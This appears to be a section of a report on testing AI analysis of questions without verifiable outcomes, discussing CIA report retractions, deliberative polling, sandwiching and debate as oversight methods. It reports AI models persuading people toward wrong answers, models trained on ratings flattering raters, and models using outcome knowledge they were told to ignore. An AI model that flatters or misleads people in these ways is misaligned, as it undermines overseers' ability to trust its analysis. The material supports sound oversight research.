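Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested a scorecard based on the tradecraft standards. Users trusted an AI system more when it scored higher, but the researchers caution that users and higher-scoring systems may not perform better together.

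### The CIA's retractions

Experienced reviewers can apply the same standards and reach opposite verdicts. On 20 February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 intelligence products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade. An internal review led by Ellis agreed that the 19 products fell short of the tradecraft standards and were not politically independent.

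The CIA released redacted versions of three of the retracted reports. One, from the Biden administration, covered women's role in white violent extremism. Another, from the Obama administration, covered pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and the third, from the first Trump administration, covered shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the retraction and said he had been sending such reports back for years because they "contain no intelligence" (Lyngaas, 2026, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*).

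Critics said the administration was itself politicizing intelligence. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that political appointees appeared to be dictating what analysis was acceptable (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). Stabile's *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (2026) cites former officials who read the released reports and found no sign of bias or poor tradecraft. Stabile also argues that events bore out the extremism report, pointing to Dallas Humber, a propagandist and recruiter for a terrorist group who was sentenced to 30 years in prison in 2025.

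The Humber case is some evidence that the report was accurate, but one case can't establish a trend, and an accurate report can still be biased in what it emphasizes. The CIA's case is also hard to assess, because its announcement doesn't list the standards each report failed and the public can read only three of the 19. If an AI had written these reports, its grades would have depended heavily on who graded them.

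The dispute could also affect the human baseline. *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* warns that the retractions may teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, told Reuters there was "absolutely evidence" of analysts hesitating to write on potentially controversial topics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. If he is right, an AI could match the analysts' published conclusions by copying their caution, yet differ from what they privately believe.

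A tester can check whether a report's conclusion affects its grade. The tester takes evenly balanced evidence, writes two reports with the same sources, caveats and structure but opposite conclusions, and gives each to a different group of graders. If one report scores much higher, the graders are probably responding to the conclusion.

### Giving people more time

Another substitute for an outcome is the conclusion people reach after thinking for longer. If analysts who haven't seen an AI's answer keep moving toward it as they work, that is some evidence that the AI reached the conclusion they were heading for. This assumes that more thought improves judgment, and that how analysts' views have shifted after a few days predicts where they would end up.

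The best evidence on how far people change their views comes from deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, invite them to spend a weekend reading balanced briefings, talking in moderated small groups and questioning experts who disagree, and then repeat the survey. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin and colleagues report that more than 500 American voters deliberated on five major issues this way. Their views on policy became much less polarized, compared with a control group that didn't deliberate.

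The changes can be large. Texas electricity companies held a series of these polls in the 1990s, and the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent. Agreement with an AI that recommended paying more would have risen by 32 points over the weekend, while agreement with one that recommended the opposite would have fallen by as much. A survey taken beforehand would have found customers almost evenly split and given little hint of which AI would match their considered opinions.

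Deliberative polls don't show that people moved toward the truth, and questions of value may have no true answer. The organizers also choose the briefings and the experts, which may influence people's conclusions. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) studied an Australian citizens' jury and found that opinions changed more while jurors were absorbing information than during the formal discussion that followed. Participants in a deliberative poll get a weekend, which is far longer than the few minutes Evans and colleagues gave their volunteers, but an analyst may spend weeks on a difficult question.

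A study lasting weeks could work like this:

1. Have everyone record an independent judgment after an hour with the source material.
2. Randomly assign people to continue with the sources alone, with the AI's argument, with an equally polished AI argument for the opposite conclusion, or with both arguments.
3. Give every group the same number of working hours over three weeks, with no other access to AI.
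4. Record conclusions, probabilities and reasons after a day, a week and three weeks, and again two months later.

Only the group given the sources alone tests the equivalence claim. The other groups show how much an AI's argument changes people's final conclusions. Suppose 40 percent of people agree with the AI at the start, and three weeks later agreement is 55 percent among those who had only the sources and 75 percent among those who also read its argument. Reading the argument accounts for the extra 20 points.

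Such a study would take a lot of labor. Each group would need about 173 people for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 55 percent on one question. If each person worked for five days, four groups would take about 3,500 person-days. Giving each person several questions would spread the effort, but each question would need its own days of work.

### Sandwiching

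In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study how people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Researchers choose tasks on which the AI is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. The approach became known as sandwiching because the AI sits between the two groups. The non-experts work with the AI to get the best answers they can, without help from the experts, who then check the results.

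Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simple version. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions and timed reading-comprehension questions while chatting with an unreliable AI. They did substantially better than the AI alone or people without help. This shows that people can get useful information from an AI without trusting all of its output. But the questions had known answers, which replaced the experts' check.

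When no outcome settles a question, sandwiching compares answers with experts' conclusions instead of ground truth. An agency could have new recruits work with an AI to assess a leader's motives, then check whether they reach the same conclusion as specialists who have studied the leader for years. If a way of working with the AI reliably brought recruits to the specialists' conclusions, the agency might also use it on questions that are too hard for the specialists.

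That last step assumes that what helps recruits catch up with specialists will also help specialists evaluate an AI that has surpassed them. It may not, because recruits can fail because they lack facts the specialists know, while specialists may fail because they all share a mistaken assumption. Sandwiching also works poorly if the specialists disagree. If they are split 60 to 40 on the leader's motives, a recruit who reaches the minority's conclusion hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

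### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs argue for different answers and criticize each other's arguments, and a human judge decides who is right. Irving and his colleagues hoped that refuting a false claim would be easier than defending it, so a judge who couldn't find the truth alone could recognize it during the debate.

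In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about texts that only the AI debaters could read. The judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. Much of the benefit may have come from quotations the debaters supplied, which analysts who already have the sources wouldn't need.

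Studies from 2026 are more mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before the debate to separate its effect from what they already knew. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the p-value of 1.0 provides no support for that claim. Debate sometimes made weaker AI judges more accurate and sometimes less.

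*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more positive about AI judges. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer, and with showing the judge only the answer. It found that debate helped weaker judges, but it tested only subjects with verifiable answers. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) planted rhetorical strategies in debates with known correct answers to see whether they gave one side an advantage with human judges. It concluded that judges' biases compromise debate.

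Even if debate improves accuracy, 57.6 percent is far too low to treat the judge's verdict as ground truth. Questions about motives or values may also lack a decisive fact that one debater could use to expose the other's mistake.

### Did people accept the conclusion or the way it was argued?

People may come to agree with an AI during a debate or long conversation because it argues well. The always-wrong chatbot described earlier persuaded people about as often as the always-right one when they received no feedback, and people never get feedback on questions without outcomes.

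Larger experiments also separate persuasiveness from truth. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had an AI and paid people try to steer quiz-takers toward right or wrong answers. The AI was more persuasive in both directions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Training and prompting made the models more persuasive, largely by getting them to use more information, but also made their claims less accurate. An argument full of facts may look like careful analysis, so analysts could find this kind of persuasion hard to notice.

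Waiting for the effect of an AI's arguments to wear off may not help. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The AI was arguing against mostly false beliefs. But since agreement can last this long after a short conversation, lasting agreement alone is weak evidence that people thought the question through for themselves.

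A tester can measure persuasiveness directly by having the same AI argue each side to different people. Suppose 40 percent of analysts think a leader ordered a missile test for domestic reasons:

| | Agree after AI argues for domestic reasons | Agree after AI argues against |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 70% | 15% |
| Case B | 70% | 38% |

If the AI can move analysts a long way in either direction, their agreement reveals little about the evidence. If it has much more success arguing one side, that suggests the evidence favors that side, although an explanation can also be easier to argue because it is familiar or makes a better story.

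### Extrapolating from questions with outcomes

An agency might also trust an AI on unscored questions because it does well on scored ones. This is reasonable if both kinds of question require similar evidence and reasoning. An AI that has correctly judged from satellite images whether hundreds of factories make weapons probably deserves some trust on a similar factory that inspectors can never visit.

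The case is weaker when the evidence is different. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests AI on several stages of a cybersecurity analyst's work, from sorting articles to writing a threat report. According to the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), models could produce structured drafts in the early stages, but none wrote acceptable reports when they had to work out who was behind a complex attack. Those models are no longer the best available, but their success in the early stages would have been a poor guide to their performance in the last one.

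Correct forecasts also may not show that an AI understands why something happened. Suppose it correctly predicts that a leader will dismiss a general. The forecast is correct whether the leader fears a coup or thinks the general is incompetent. A tester can learn more by asking what else each explanation predicts. Suppose a leader who fears a coup is 60 percent likely to expand the presidential guard within six months, and a leader who doesn't is 20 percent likely to. If the coup explanation starts at 50 percent probability, an expansion would raise it to 75 percent. Part of the question about motive can then be scored, but the 60 and 20 percent are themselves judgments that analysts may dispute.

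Long horizons are another reason for doubt, because different things matter over a year than over a month, and an AI and analysts who forecast equally well a month ahead might not do so a year ahead. Testers can measure how each side's accuracy declines between one month and two years, but extending that trend to 2060 would be a guess. Testing on older events doesn't solve the problem if the AI already has information about the outcomes. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to pretend not to know an outcome doesn't reliably stop it from using that information. The same problem affects counterfactuals, since a model that has information about a war's outbreak may overestimate how likely the war was beforehand.

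Finally, an AI may have learned to answer the two kinds of question differently. Developers can train models on mathematics and programming by checking the answers automatically. Where they can't check answers, they often rely on human ratings, which can favor responses that flatter the rater. An AI trained on such ratings might agree with people about motives and values because raters preferred agreement. Testing its accuracy on scored questions wouldn't reveal this, and its agreement with people on unscored ones could be mistaken for good analysis.

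### When the AI's reasons take weeks to explain

A capable AI may reach a conclusion for reasons that no analyst would have thought of, but that analysts would accept after three weeks of explanation. If the test compares the AI's conclusion with what analysts would conclude without its help, the AI fails even if it is right. Comparing it with what they would conclude after hearing the explanation avoids this problem, but a persuasive AI could then pass even if it is mistaken.

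The second kind of match deserves more trust when people can check the reasons for themselves. In the shipping-company case, the fifth analyst changed the other four analysts' minds by pointing to a shared address, which anyone could look up. An argument with 40 steps is much harder to check. If each step has a 98 percent chance of being right and the errors are unrelated, the chance that all 40 are right is about 45 percent. Analysts could reasonably accept every step and still reach a conclusion that the argument doesn't adequately support.

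Testers could divide a long argument among several people, who check individual steps against the sources without knowing the conclusion. Others could look for missing evidence and build the best case against the argument. If the argument holds up, analysts have better grounds for accepting it than if the AI had only persuaded them.
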